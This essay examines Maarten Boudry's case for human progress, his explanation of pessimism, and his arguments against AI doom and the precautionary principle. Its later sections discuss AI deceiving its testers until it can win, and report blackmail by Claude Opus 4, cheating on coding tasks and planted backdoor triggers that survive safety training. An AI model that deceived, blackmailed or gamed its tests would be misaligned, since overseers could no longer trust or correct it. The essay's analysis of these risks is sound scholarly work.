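# Maarten Boudry on Human Progress, Doom Narratives and the Risk from AI

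## Boudry's case for progress and his explanation of pessimism

Maarten Boudry, born in 1984, is a Belgian philosopher of science who writes about pseudoscience, conspiracy theories, human progress and, since 2024, the claim that advanced AI threatens humanity. He earned his doctorate at Ghent University in 2011 and, according to his *Curriculum vitae*, was the first holder of Ghent's Etienne Vermeersch Chair, devoted to critical thinking, from 2019 to 2023. In late 2023 he was a fellow of the Roots of Progress Institute, an American non-profit that supports writers on progress. The Foresight Institute's profile *Maarten Boudry* lists more than fifty academic papers, two edited volumes and six popular books in Dutch. His last Ghent contract ran to the end of 2025, and in his 2026 essay *What Does AI Want?* he writes that he has left academia "for the time being".

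AI existential risk is the risk that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad gives the leading version of the worry, which is that artificial agents may seek power and disempower humanity in the process. Thorstad and Boudry both think the argument for this fails. Boudry also agrees with the psychologist Steven Pinker that "superintelligence", a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual task, is an incoherent term.

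Boudry's interest in AI grew out of his interest in progress. On his fellow's page at the Roots of Progress Institute, *Maarten Boudry*, he recalls being pleasantly shocked to learn from the Swedish physician Hans Rosling how far the world differs from most people's picture of it. He concluded that good charts would not be enough to change minds, and that someone had to explain where pessimism and catastrophism come from. Doom narratives are accounts in which civilisation or humanity is heading for collapse or extinction. AI takeover is now among the most prominent of them, and it concerns a technology from which many believers in progress expect a great deal.

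### Three claims and the evidence for them

Boudry's optimism about progress consists of three claims that need different evidence: human life has improved by measurable standards, people underrate the improvement, and further progress is possible, though progress is "precious, recent and fragile" and not guaranteed.

In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher separates optimism about the present from optimism about the future, and grades optimism about the future by whether it takes a good future to be necessary, probable or only possible. Boudry's view of the future is near the modest end, because he denies that progress is a law of nature and says people have to work for it. Danaher thinks strong techno-optimism is indefensible, but that a modest version based on human agency may be defensible. Boudry would still need to show more to meet Danaher's definition of an optimist, which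 is someone who holds that good prevails over bad. A record of improvement does not establish that, since a bad world can improve and still be bad.

Boudry relies mostly on long-run statistics for the first claim. In his Quillette essay *The Seven Laws of Pessimism* (2024), he suggested that 2023 had been one of the best years in history, and that one could have said the same at the end of nearly every year since the millennium, except 2020 and 2021. His most striking statistic is that 130,000 people a day had escaped extreme poverty over thirty years.

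That number has come down slightly. In 2025 the World Bank raised its threshold for extreme poverty from $2.15 to $3.00 per person a day, adjusted for price differences between countries. The change added about 125 million people to the count, though the world had not become poorer (Our World in Data, *The latest World Bank data counts 125 million more people*). Max Roser, the site's founder, used the new threshold to recalculate the daily average in *The end of progress against extreme poverty?* (2025). He found that the number of people in extreme poverty fell from 2.31 billion in 1990 to 808 million in 2025, or by roughly 117,600 a day. Boudry's figure is therefore about a tenth too high as a long-run average, which hardly matters. It is also a net figure, because some people fall into poverty while others escape it, and births and deaths change the total too.

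Timing matters much more. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) projects 811 million extremely poor people in 2026, or one in ten, a share unchanged since 2019. If poverty had kept falling at its 2000–13 pace, the figure would be 243 million lower. In a September update, the World Bank (2026) estimated 824 million for 2024, which implies a net fall of some 18,000 people a day between 2024 and 2026, about a seventh of Boudry's number. If growth continues at the rates of the past decade, the Bank expects more extremely poor people in 2030 than today.

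Much of the earlier fall in extreme poverty happened in China and India. According to the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon*, the share of humanity in extreme poverty dropped from about 60 per cent in 1950 to 10 per cent in 2025. China went from a billion extremely poor people in 1990 to almost none by 2015, and India followed about a decade behind. Without these two countries, the progress looks far more modest. Most of today's poorest people live in economies that have barely grown. Roser's example is Madagascar, where output per head is about what it was in 1950 and the average income is below the poverty line, so everyone would be extremely poor even if income were shared equally. This weakens the case for extrapolating the old trend, but it supports Boudry's insistence that the poor need economic growth.

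Average consumption worldwide rose from $13 to $22 a day between 1990 and 2026, but among the extremely poor it rose only from $1.80 to $1.95, the economists Samuel Kofi Tetteh Baah and Christoph Lakner report in the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*. Part of this gap arises because anyone who passes $3.00 a day leaves the group, which limits how far its average can rise. Progress has also slowed on measures other than poverty. Of the 26 indicators listed in the World Bank's *Atlas of Global Development* (2026), 15 show the slowest progress on record.

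None of this overturns the first claim, which concerns decades and centuries. But it does mean that the 130,000 figure doesn't describe the present, and it supports the third claim, that progress can stop.

The evidence for the second claim is strong but dated. In 2017 Rosling's foundation, Gapminder, asked about 12,000 people in fourteen countries whether the share of humanity in extreme poverty had almost doubled, stayed about the same or almost halved over the previous twenty years. Only 7 per cent chose the right answer, "almost halved", compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. Most respondents were too pessimistic, as Boudry describes. However, someone who says in 2026 that the share has not fallen since 2019 is correct.

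### The seven laws of pessimism

Boudry explains why people miss an improvement on this scale with seven half-joking "laws". One of them, the Law of the Invisibility of Good News, is that progress is gradual and regress sudden. Destroying is easier than building, so a sudden event that affects many people in one place is usually a disaster, whereas people climb out of poverty over years and never make the evening news. Good news is also often just the absence of bad news, such as a plane landing safely.

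The Law of the Velocity of Bad News adds the effect of modern communications. Five centuries ago, a European would have heard about an Asian tsunami months later, if at all. Now footage arrives within minutes, and in a world of eight billion people there are always enough catastrophes to fill a news bulletin. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic, so they overestimate how often murders and terrorist attacks happen.

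Boudry turns from supply to demand with the Law of Rubbernecking. He argues that evolution favoured attention to threats because a lucky day might bring a little extra food, while an unlucky one could be fatal. He cites *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption* (Claire Robertson and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2023). The paper analysed 22,743 randomised trials in which the American website Upworthy had tested different headlines for the same story on its readers. The data covered about 105,000 headline versions, 370 million views and 5.7 million clicks. Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, while positive words lowered it.

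Randomisation makes this good evidence that the words caused the clicks. The effect on any one reader is small. Readers clicked about 1.5 times per hundred views, so another negative word brought three or four more clicks per ten thousand views. That still matters to an editor who chooses among headlines all day. But Robertson and colleagues measured clicks on a single site. They did not test whether the headlines gave readers a darker view of the world, which Boudry's explanation requires.

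Boudry next invokes the Law of Conservation of Outrage, the idea that the total amount of outrage stays constant however much the world improves, because people raise their standards as conditions get better. He supports it with a study in *Science*, *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), in which David Levari and colleagues showed volunteers a thousand dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end throughout, while for the other, the researchers cut that share in steps to 6 per cent. As blue dots became rare, the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the researchers warned them of the change or offered money for consistent answers. Volunteers also began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening ones became scarce,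 and the same shift occurred when volunteers vetting research proposals saw fewer unethical ones.

The result fits the familiar complaint that people now apply words like "violence" to ever milder things, but it is weaker than the law. Volunteers moved the boundary for ambiguous shades and went on calling plainly purple dots purple. Nothing in the experiment requires the total number of "blue" answers to stay the same, and nobody has measured whether a society's total outrage stays the same. Levari and colleagues said only that the effect "may be one source" of pessimism.

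The first of Boudry's remaining three laws, the Law of Awful Attraction, is that social media algorithms track what holds a user's attention and supply more of it, so a glance at bad news brings more bad news. The Law of Self-Effacing Solutions is that people forget a problem once they have a remedy and then resent the remedy's defects. Chemotherapy, for example, is dreadful, but untreated cancer is worse. Boudry also applies this law to Covid lockdowns, a much more disputed case because people disagree about how much harm they averted. The last law, the Law of Disinfecting Sunlight, is that an observer will hear more complaints in a freer society, because dictatorships silence them. Boudry takes this idea from the American senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan.

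The list is a plausible account of a standing bias, though some laws are more plausible than others. It is less good at explaining change over time. In his 2025 essay *The Future Used to Be Better*, Boudry argues that belief in progress has collapsed over the past half century. He cites an analysis by John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* in which words for progress and the future became about 25 per cent less frequent after the 1960s, while words for threat and worry multiplied. Human nature did not change in the 1960s, so a standing bias alone does not explain the shift, and a law under which outrage stays constant is hard to reconcile with a claim that gloom has grown. Faster media and new algorithms can account for part of the change, and Boudry looks to the history of ideas to explain the rest.

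### Climate, degrowth and the decline of the West

Boudry covers that history in his Dutch books, *Waarom de wereld niet naar de knoppen gaat* (roughly, "Why the World Isn't Falling Apart", 2019) and *Het verraad aan de verlichting* ("The Betrayal of the Enlightenment", 2025). *Filosoof Maarten Boudry* (Asselman, 2025) reports that the second book's targets include postmodernism, the politics of victimhood and what Boudry calls the "Great Green Turnaround". His central complaint is that progressives have abandoned progress. Boudry writes that Karl Marx and the suffragette Sylvia Pankhurst looked forward to abundance for all, whereas many of their heirs regard economic growth as a fetish and dismiss "technofixes" for the climate.

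Boudry supports ecomodernism, the view that dense, high-energy technology can let people prosper while leaving more room for wild nature. He illustrates it with the Dutch artist Daan Samson, who drew a small nuclear reactor in the Congo rainforest and meant it sincerely. A Rotterdam arts committee called Samson's project preposterous for its lack of critical reflection. Boudry counts avoidable emissions among the harms of opposing nuclear power. He objects to degrowth, the proposal that rich countries deliberately produce and consume less. According to the summary of one of his essays on Human Progress, a website of the libertarian Cato Institute, calls for degrowth may become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

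Danaher lists a "sustainability critique" among five main objections to techno-optimism, and two supporters of degrowth have quantified one version of it. In *Is Green Growth Happening?*, Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel (2023) found eleven high-income countries whose economies grew between 2013 and 2019 while their carbon emissions fell, even counting emissions from imported goods. At the rates those countries achieved, they would need more than 220 years on average to cut emissions by 95 per cent. Vogel and Hickel do not address Boudry, but the objection applies directly to him. Growth and clean technology would have to cut emissions several times faster than they have so far to solve the problem.

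Boudry replies to this kind of objection that past rates reflect past choices, such as the retreat from nuclear power, and that a society that gives up on innovation guarantees the failure it predicts. He admits that this means trusting in things nobody has invented yet, and calls it a "rational leap of faith". The reply is fair, since the 220-year figure is an extrapolation and not a physical limit, but it shows only that faster cuts are possible. Whether they will come in time depends on how fast countries build and replace equipment, and that rate can't be worked out from the seven laws or the history of progress.

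World Bank figures support Boudry on a narrower point. Ending extreme poverty would add less than 5 per cent to global emissions, so concern for the climate is no reason to keep the poorest countries poor. Most advocates of degrowth would agree, since their proposals are for rich countries. The Bank also finds that the share of people at high risk from climate hazards fell from one in three in 2010 to one in six in 2024, which is consistent with his view that richer societies cope better. However, its economists held the share of people exposed to hazards fixed in that calculation, so the fall reflects better protection and doesn't show whether the hazards have changed.

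Boudry uses his seventh law to explain the belief that the West is in decline. In an interview with Human Progress, he describes how Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a contributor to the *Encyclopédie*, won an academy's prize with an essay that blamed the sciences for the decay of virtue. Boudry favors what he calls a supply-side explanation, that people everywhere want to complain and free societies let them do it without punishment. He doubts that Western self-reproach comes from Christian guilt, as some writers claim, partly because the nationalist right attacks liberal modernity without any sign of guilt. He concludes that loud complaint is a sign of health. It may be, but people in a free country that really was declining would also complain loudly, so complaint alone doesn't show whether a country is healthy.

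### Explaining a fear and refuting it

The same difficulty affects the whole explanation of pessimism. If all seven laws are true, people would be gloomy whether or not the world was getting worse, so their gloom is poor evidence that it is. But any particular warning may still be true. A volunteer in Levari's experiment who has become too ready to say "blue" is sometimes looking at a blue dot, and the only way to find out is to examine the dot. The laws also describe audiences for news, so they do little to discredit a warning that rests on a chain of argument, such as the case for AI power-seeking. A critic has to address the argument itself, as Thorstad does by attacking its premises.

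The record of progress does not settle the matter either, because a rising average carries little information about rare catastrophes. If a disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of striking in any year, the chance of two hundred years without it is 0.999^200, or about 82 per cent. We should therefore expect two centuries of improving statistics even if the hazard is real, and the chance of the disaster striking in the next hundred years is still nearly one in ten. The record is even weaker evidence about extinction, since nobody would be left to record it. There is also no two-hundred-year record for a hazard that comes from a new technology.

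The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen opens *Which Future?* (2026), a talk on the risks of AI, with a case of this sort. In 1954, the American designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected a blast of 6 megatons but got 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Catching the mistake beforehand required checking the physics, because statistics on living standards could not have revealed it.

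Boudry's first law, that regress comes all at once, allows for such events. He does not claim that progress elsewhere makes AI safe, and he says the dangers of AI may not be as exaggerated as those of nuclear energy or genetically modified crops. His direct argument against AI takeover relies instead on a theory of how evolution shapes creatures and why it has not shaped machines in the same way.

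## How beliefs resist refutation, and whether AI doom is such a belief

The seven laws may explain why people come to believe doom narratives, but not why they keep believing when the predicted disaster fails to arrive. Boudry worked on this second question long before he wrote about AI. Two chapters of his doctoral dissertation, *Here be Dragons* (2011), address it, and he also published them as papers with his supervisor, the philosopher Johan Braeckman.

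### Excuses from outside and from within

Both chapters rely on a distinction between two ways of protecting a belief. An immunizing strategy is an argument brought in from outside a belief system that makes the system more or less invulnerable to criticism or evidence. An epistemic defence mechanism has the same effect but is part of the system's own structure.

Astrologers' vague predictions are an example of an immunizing strategy. A line such as "a father-figure stands behind you" fits many events, some literally and others only as metaphor, so a reader will probably find a match and take it for the intended meaning. Astrological theory doesn't require this vagueness. An astrologer could make precise predictions and still be an astrologer, though failed predictions might soon force them to quit.

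Freud's idea of "resistance" is a defence mechanism. In his theory, everyone represses certain wishes and struggles to keep them out of consciousness. The theory therefore implies that critics of psychoanalysis will resist it, and that their resistance will look like reasoned objection. Anyone who accepts Freud's picture of the mind thus also has an answer to its critics. Conspiracy theorists can treat evidence in much the same way. If a powerful group has staged a cover-up, official documents should support the official story, so believers can take a document that contradicts their theory as a sign of how good the cover-up is.

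Boudry asks who has the authority to decide where a theory ends and its defenders' excuses begin, and concludes that there is often no objective answer. For example, some parapsychologists explained failed experiments by proposing that sceptical observers emit a negative psychic force. This looks like an excuse to outsiders, but it follows from the theory if psychic forces are elusive by nature, as other parapsychologists hold.

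Scientists also rescue theories. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept Newton's physics and proposed an unseen planet, which turned out to be Neptune. Boudry follows the philosopher Imre Lakatos in asking what a rescue achieves besides saving the theory. Proposing a planet gave astronomers something to look for, whereas proposing a negative psychic force only explains away the failures.

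### Why such beliefs last

People seldom ignore evidence against their beliefs outright, because they like to think of themselves as fair. Boudry describes a 1979 experiment in which Charles Lord and colleagues gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Each side found more flaws in the study it disliked. People can believe what they want only as far as they can construct a justification, and a belief system with ready-made answers makes that easier. Intelligence may not help, since clever people construct better justifications.

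Boudry also argues that such systems arise without anyone designing them. Many beliefs compete for attention and memory, and the ones that survive to be passed on are those whose holders happen on a good excuse for counterexamples. For example, a psychic who agrees to a controlled test will disappoint her followers, while one who believes that sceptics disturb the vibrations stays in business, and may be perfectly sincere. Boudry therefore thinks it is usually a mistake to accuse believers of fraud.

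The account is plausible but rests mostly on case studies, and Boudry concedes that resistance to evidence may affect a belief's spread only slightly compared with other influences.

### When a prophecy fails

Prophecies that name a date are the clearest cases. Boudry's main example is the Jehovah's Witnesses, who predicted Christ's return for 1873–74 and afterwards argued that he had come as an invisible spirit. Boudry calls this a deflationary revision, because it replaces a bold claim with one that nobody can check. His theory also covers vague threats, such as those in the verses of Nostradamus, where any line that has matched nothing so far can still be read as a prediction about the future. It also covers believers who explain away their critics. The creationist Henry Morris believed that Satan had introduced the theory of evolution, which made its supporters victims of a deception.

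Two other common ways to escape refutation, moving the date and saying that the warning averted the disaster, are not among Boudry's types, though his theory extends to them easily. A forecaster who moves a date and explains the error has learnt something, but repeatedly moving it without explanation makes the forecast uninformative, because it no longer risks being wrong. *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an essay in Palladium, describes a similar pattern across whole cultures, in which a new feared mechanism replaces one that has lost credibility, as nuclear winter replaced worldwide radiation poisoning. But the new mechanism may come from different people with better evidence, and the essay grants that each prediction needs judging on its own reasoning.

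The claim that a warning averted a disaster is hard to check because nobody can rerun history without the warning. It is sometimes true, as when manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It is more credible when those who gave the warning said beforehand what action would be enough, and why. Religion News Service points out that religious apocalypticism and AI doom both tend to say that some people will be spared if a condition is met, such as being faithful or developers aligning AI with human values. A doctor's warning has the same form, so the condition is not a flaw in itself, but it does mean that survival alone could never show the warning to have been wrong.

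The most famous study of failed prophecy now looks unreliable. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, predicted a great flood for 21 December and told her followers that flying saucers would rescue them. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues reported that when no flood came, the group said God had called it off because of their goodness, and then recruited harder than ever. Boudry cites the book as a classic illustration of how beliefs resist refutation. But in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly uses newly unsealed archives to show that the group had been recruiting well before December and soon gave up the belief. Martin recanted, the group dissolved, and one of the psychologists had posed as a spiritual authority and influenced events.

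Kelly also disputes the wider claim that religious movements usually survive a failed prophecy, since scholars find surviving groups more easily than defunct ones. An influential 1985 review listed five survivors, but two had fallen apart at once, another had lost many members, and the fate of a fourth cannot be verified. This weakens Boudry's statement that committed believers rarely admit failure, which he based on the same literature. It does less harm to his selection account, under which many prophetic groups should die out. Still, Martin's followers had a ready excuse and left anyway, so an excuse is not enough to keep a belief alive.

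### What Boudry says about AI, and what others say

Boudry's theory seems well suited to arguing against AI doom, but he does not appear to have used it that way. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he calls the argument from instrumental convergence "weak and speculative". Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as survival and resources. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he says the argument rests on "contested assumptions". His essay on HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, traces the fear of AI doom to people's habit of projecting animal instincts onto machines.

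Boudry is more respectful of Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argues that natural selection will produce selfish AI. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich find that argument uncompelling as it stands, but accept that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could pose a grave danger. Boudry also writes that it would be foolish to dismiss self-replicating AI as "moonshine". All of these are ordinary objections to an argument, made on the assumption that evidence and reasoning can settle the matter.

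Other critics do make the charge. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) summarises a 2016 talk in which the programmer Maciej Cegłowski called the fear of AI "Religion 2.0" and said it was "completely inaccessible to experiment". The second remark is out of date, because Anthropic and others now run experiments on how AI models behave when their goals conflict with their instructions.

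Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a more careful case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have an interest in the outcome because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work, according to its critics, will destroy the world. They argue against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that AI trained with present methods will acquire alien preferences and, once powerful enough, kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

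Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, not for a hostile superintelligence as proof. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers parables instead. Its online appendix lists real incidents, including blackmail by the model Claude Opus 4, regular cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and antisemitic outbursts from Grok. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is recognisably human and is therefore evidence against alien drives. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee language models as capable and friendly as today's, yet maintain that their theory was always compatible with such models. They call the method theological because Yudkowsky and Soares reason at length about ideal, all-powerful beings that nobody can observe, and end with a choice between salvation and extinction.

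Part of this fits Boudry's theory well. If an AI's preferences are "practically impossible to predict", as Yudkowsky and Soares write, then flattery, cheating and blackmail can all count as confirmation, much as many different events can confirm a horoscope. But the "human drives" hypothesis is no easier to refute, since there is very little that humans don't do. There is also a tension in the essay, because if the friendliness of current models counts against the theory, the theory is falsifiable. Barnett and colleagues could answer that the original theory failed and its defenders reinterpreted it, but that would be a complaint about the defenders and would leave open whether a better version of the theory is true.

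AI safety writers have several replies. One reader responded to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site many of whose users work on AI risk. The reader wrote that many of the relevant behaviours won't appear until AI is very capable, and that when researchers produce them in a laboratory, critics dismiss the set-up as a toy example. Another reader thought the word "alien" was a distraction, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too. That seems right, so evidence that AI behaves like humans would not establish that it is safe.

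Others reply that a prediction can be falsified only relative to a rival prediction. People who worried about AI early on predicted general, agent-like systems when many sceptics expected narrow tools, and that prediction has held up well. Its success doesn't count against Boudry or Barnett and colleagues, whose arguments don't depend on AI remaining weak. Barnett and colleagues point out that language models became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5, but this likewise doesn't count against Yudkowsky and Soares, who also expect developers to manage weak systems. Neither side has tested its view on an AI that could win a conflict with humanity.

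### The AI that waits

The hardest claim to test is that a dangerous AI would behave well until it could win, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the "treacherous turn". *On epistemic black holes* (Boudry and Hofhuis, 2024) describes a closely similar kind of belief system, one that posits intelligent agents who deliberately evade detection and therefore predicts that there will be no evidence for it. The paper's most obvious examples are unfounded conspiracy theories. Some philosophers reject this criticism, including Boudry's version, and hold that each conspiracy theory should be judged on its own merits.

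Passing many tests is good evidence that a model is harmless, unless a hostile model would deceive its testers almost perfectly, or the tests are so alike that a hostile model able to pass one could pass them all. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has hidden hostile aims. If hostile and harmless models would both pass every test, passing leaves that figure at 10 per cent. But if a hostile model has a one in ten chance of giving itself away in each test, independently of the others, its chance of passing fifty tests is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent. If a harmless model would still pass every test, a model that passes all fifty has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of being hostile.

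Yudkowsky and Soares, however, don't claim that good behaviour makes hostility more likely, as a conspiracy theorist would by treating missing evidence as support. They say only that a friendly manner is weak evidence about a model trained to be friendly, which is reasonable. Their suspicion therefore needs another basis. They argue that, of the possible goals that would lead an AI to act nicely, most would be disastrous if it pursued them hard. Barnett and colleagues answer with the example of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. Most conceivable motives for sharing food may be sinister too, but nobody infers that the cookies are poisoned.

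Counting possible goals gives a probability only if training picks among them more or less at random, and developers train for particular behaviour. On the other hand, people have long experience of coworkers and very little of advanced AI. Boudry and Hofhuis identify a related weakness of theories about hidden agents, which is that many alternatives are possible. The same good behaviour fits an AI that hides hostile aims, one that hides benevolent aims, and one that hides nothing. Someone who favours the hostile version needs an argument about what training does.

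The claim also becomes easier to test if AI improves gradually. Barnett and colleagues compare future systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't conquer the world either. Some AI systems in that middle range should be able to attempt deception without yet being good at it, and researchers should catch some of them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that grown dragons roast their captors whether they grew quickly or slowly. This assumes that the dragons wait until they are grown, and some would surely attack too early.

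The blackmail by Claude Opus 4 might be a misjudgement of this kind. Boudry thinks such behaviour mostly reflects the models' ability to continue a story, so a model placed in a story about a rogue AI writes what a rogue AI would do. This explanation could also make his own view hard to refute. Experimenters can test it by removing the cues that suggest a story, or by changing whether the model sees signs that it is being watched. They can also plant a hidden trigger for bad behaviour and see whether safety training removes it. In a passage Boudry quotes, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels say that such triggers persist. That would show that bad behaviour can survive safety training undetected, but not that it arises without someone planting it.

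Dated forecasts, such as that AI will be able to do a software engineer's job by a given year, are easier to check than any of this. One reader of the essay by Barnett and colleagues offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. But such a bet concerns what AI will be able to do and when, so neither side would learn from the result what AI would do with that ability.

A claim can be true even if nobody can test it yet. Careful embezzlers behave well until they control the accounts, which is why companies audit employees who have given no cause for suspicion. Boudry himself writes that a theory rescued by an untestable assumption is not necessarily false, and that a later experiment may make the assumption testable. By his definition, an immunized belief resists argument as well as evidence. But the case for AI takeover is open to argument, and Thorstad could attack its premises without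 waiting for a superintelligence.

The difficulty of testing should still limit anyone's confidence. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature AI's preferences will match ours. Critics object that a theory that supports such near-certainty about the outcome should also make precise predictions about the steps leading to it. The usual answer is that we can predict an outcome without predicting the steps, as when a novice plays a chess grandmaster. But we expect the grandmaster to win because we have seen thousands of such games and know he is trying to beat the novice.

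## Precaution, false alarms and the safety record of technology

Governments often have to decide what to do about a danger before anyone can test whether it is real. One rule for such cases, the precautionary principle, is to restrict a technology that could cause serious harm, even without proof that it will. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) apply this principle to AI in *Reply to Boudry*. They accept that experts disagree about the size of the threat, but argue that because some experts think society could collapse, "the only acceptable action" is to address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion.

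Boudry answers them in *What Does AI Want?* with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. The precautionary principle tells governments to avoid a new technology if someone can describe a way in which it might do great harm.
2. Avoiding a technology also does harm, because people lose its benefits.
3. The principle does not give that loss equal weight.
4. Where the benefits are large enough, following the principle therefore does more harm than good, as it did with nuclear energy, genetically modified crops and certain vaccines.

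Boudry concludes that a blanket appeal to the precautionary principle is unconvincing, but he says he is open to regulating AI as governments regulate dangerous research on viruses.

Whether the principle neglects lost benefits depends on its wording. The Rio Declaration of 1992, which both sides cite, says that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. A ban is not cost-effective if the benefits it blocks outweigh the harm it prevents, so this version allows for Boudry's point. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, quotes two stricter versions. A United Nations charter of 1982 says activities "should not proceed" while their possible harms are poorly understood, and a 1998 declaration by environmentalists puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Müller and colleagues quote the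 Rio text but mention no limit on cost in their own demand, so the objection applies better to that demand than to the declaration.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar and long-standing critic of the precautionary principle, goes further than Boudry. He argues that a strict version of the principle forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between, because every option carries risks. In his view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some risks and ignore others. They mind losses more than they value equal gains, and they tend to think of nature as benign. For example, they notice the risks of a new reactor but overlook those of the coal plant that will run in its place.

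### Nuclear power, Golden Rice and a vaccine

Boudry says that misplaced caution about nuclear energy has caused billions of tons of avoidable emissions and tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. In *Implications of energy and CO2 emission changes in Japan and Germany*, Kharecha and Sato (2019) estimated that Japan and Germany could have prevented 28,000 deaths and 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions by the end of 2017 if, after the 2011 Fukushima accident, they had cut coal power instead of nuclear power by the same amount. To estimate the deaths, they multiplied the lost nuclear output by the difference in deaths per unit of electricity between coal and nuclear power. They say the actual death rates could be between half and 1.3 times the central values they used. Boudry's numbers are therefore about right.

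But the 28,000 deaths include those Japan and Germany could have prevented by closing coal plants they already had. Japan mostly replaced its reactors with gas, which pollutes far less than coal. Over those seven years it generated 155 terawatt-hours more from coal than it would have at the 2010 rate, and 633 more from gas. At Kharecha and Sato's rates of 12 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal and 0.77 for gas, the switch itself killed about 2,300 people, or somewhat more if we include the oil Japan also burned.

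Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data from power plants and found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the output lost to Germany's closures. They put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths due to air pollution. An earlier working paper by Jarvis and colleagues (2019) had estimated about $12 billion, and the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reported the death toll behind that higher figure. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019) estimates that people in Japan used less energy as electricity prices rose, and that more of them died in very cold weather as a result than died from the accident.

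Boudry adds that all this was to avoid "trivial amounts of radiation". That fairly describes a reactor in normal operation, but governments were trying to prevent another accident. Fukushima contaminated farmland and displaced tens of thousands of people for years, though according to United Nations studies it is not expected to cause widespread physical illness. Boudry's verdict on nuclear power still holds up, because Jarvis and colleagues conclude that the German phase-out would look worthwhile only to policymakers who significantly overestimated the risk or cost of an accident.

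His other two cases are less secure. Scientists engineered Golden Rice to supply vitamin A, and Boudry claims that banning it led to tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. That is harder to check than deaths from coal smoke, because it depends on how many poor families would have grown and eaten the rice, and from what year. Still, a ban could plausibly have increased such cases. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, warns that aggressive rules on modified food could take cheap nutrition away from very poor people. Defenders of precaution reply that the possible harm from modified crops is far greater. LSE's *Risky Business* reports the argument of Read and colleagues that these crops carry a risk of ruin, since nobody has done long-term studies of unlikely but extreme damage to ecosystems. Sunstein thinks that modified crops and nuclear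 power now look "badly out of date" as examples of where to plan for the worst.

Boudry says that Denmark, the UK and then many other countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although Covid caused far more clots than the vaccine did. Denmark did suspend it, but the UK kept using it and offered younger adults other vaccines. Boudry's argument leaves out whether people had such an alternative. Covid is the right comparison for an older person who had none, because going without AstraZeneca was dangerous. A thirty-year-old who could soon have a different vaccine was choosing between two vaccines, so caution did little harm.

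### Harms that allow a second try

Boudry does not claim that AI's dangers are as exaggerated as those of nuclear energy or genetically modified crops. He notes that even Sunstein allows for an "anti-catastrophe principle" when a new technology's risks are truly bad and irreversible. He also grants that if the experts who warn of catastrophe are right, not even permanent bliss or immortality would justify gambling with human civilisation.

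An invented example shows why irreversibility matters. Suppose a country of 10 million people can adopt a technology that will save 2,000 lives a year, or 100,000 over fifty years. There is a one-in-ten chance of an accident that kills 50,000 people, after which engineers fix the fault and the country carries on. The expected loss is 5,000 lives, a twentieth of the benefit. Even if the accident were certain, the technology would save 50,000 more lives than it took, so no estimate of the probability could justify a ban.

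Now suppose the accident would kill everyone. A one-in-ten chance of that is an expected loss of a million lives, ten times the benefit. Whether the technology is worth having now depends on the probability of the accident, which must be below about 1 per cent. That limit falls much further if we count the future generations who would never be born. Greater benefits would raise it, especially if the technology might prevent extinction from another cause.

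The country could also wait a year and run tests. The delay would lead to 2,000 deaths, but testing would save more lives than that on average if it cut the chance of extinction by more than one in 5,000. Some precautions may require even less sacrifice. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that certain policies would make AI safer without meaningfully slowing innovation, and that governments should avoid overregulating now while they build their capacity to act later. Boudry's objection has little force against such policies, because people would lose hardly any benefits.

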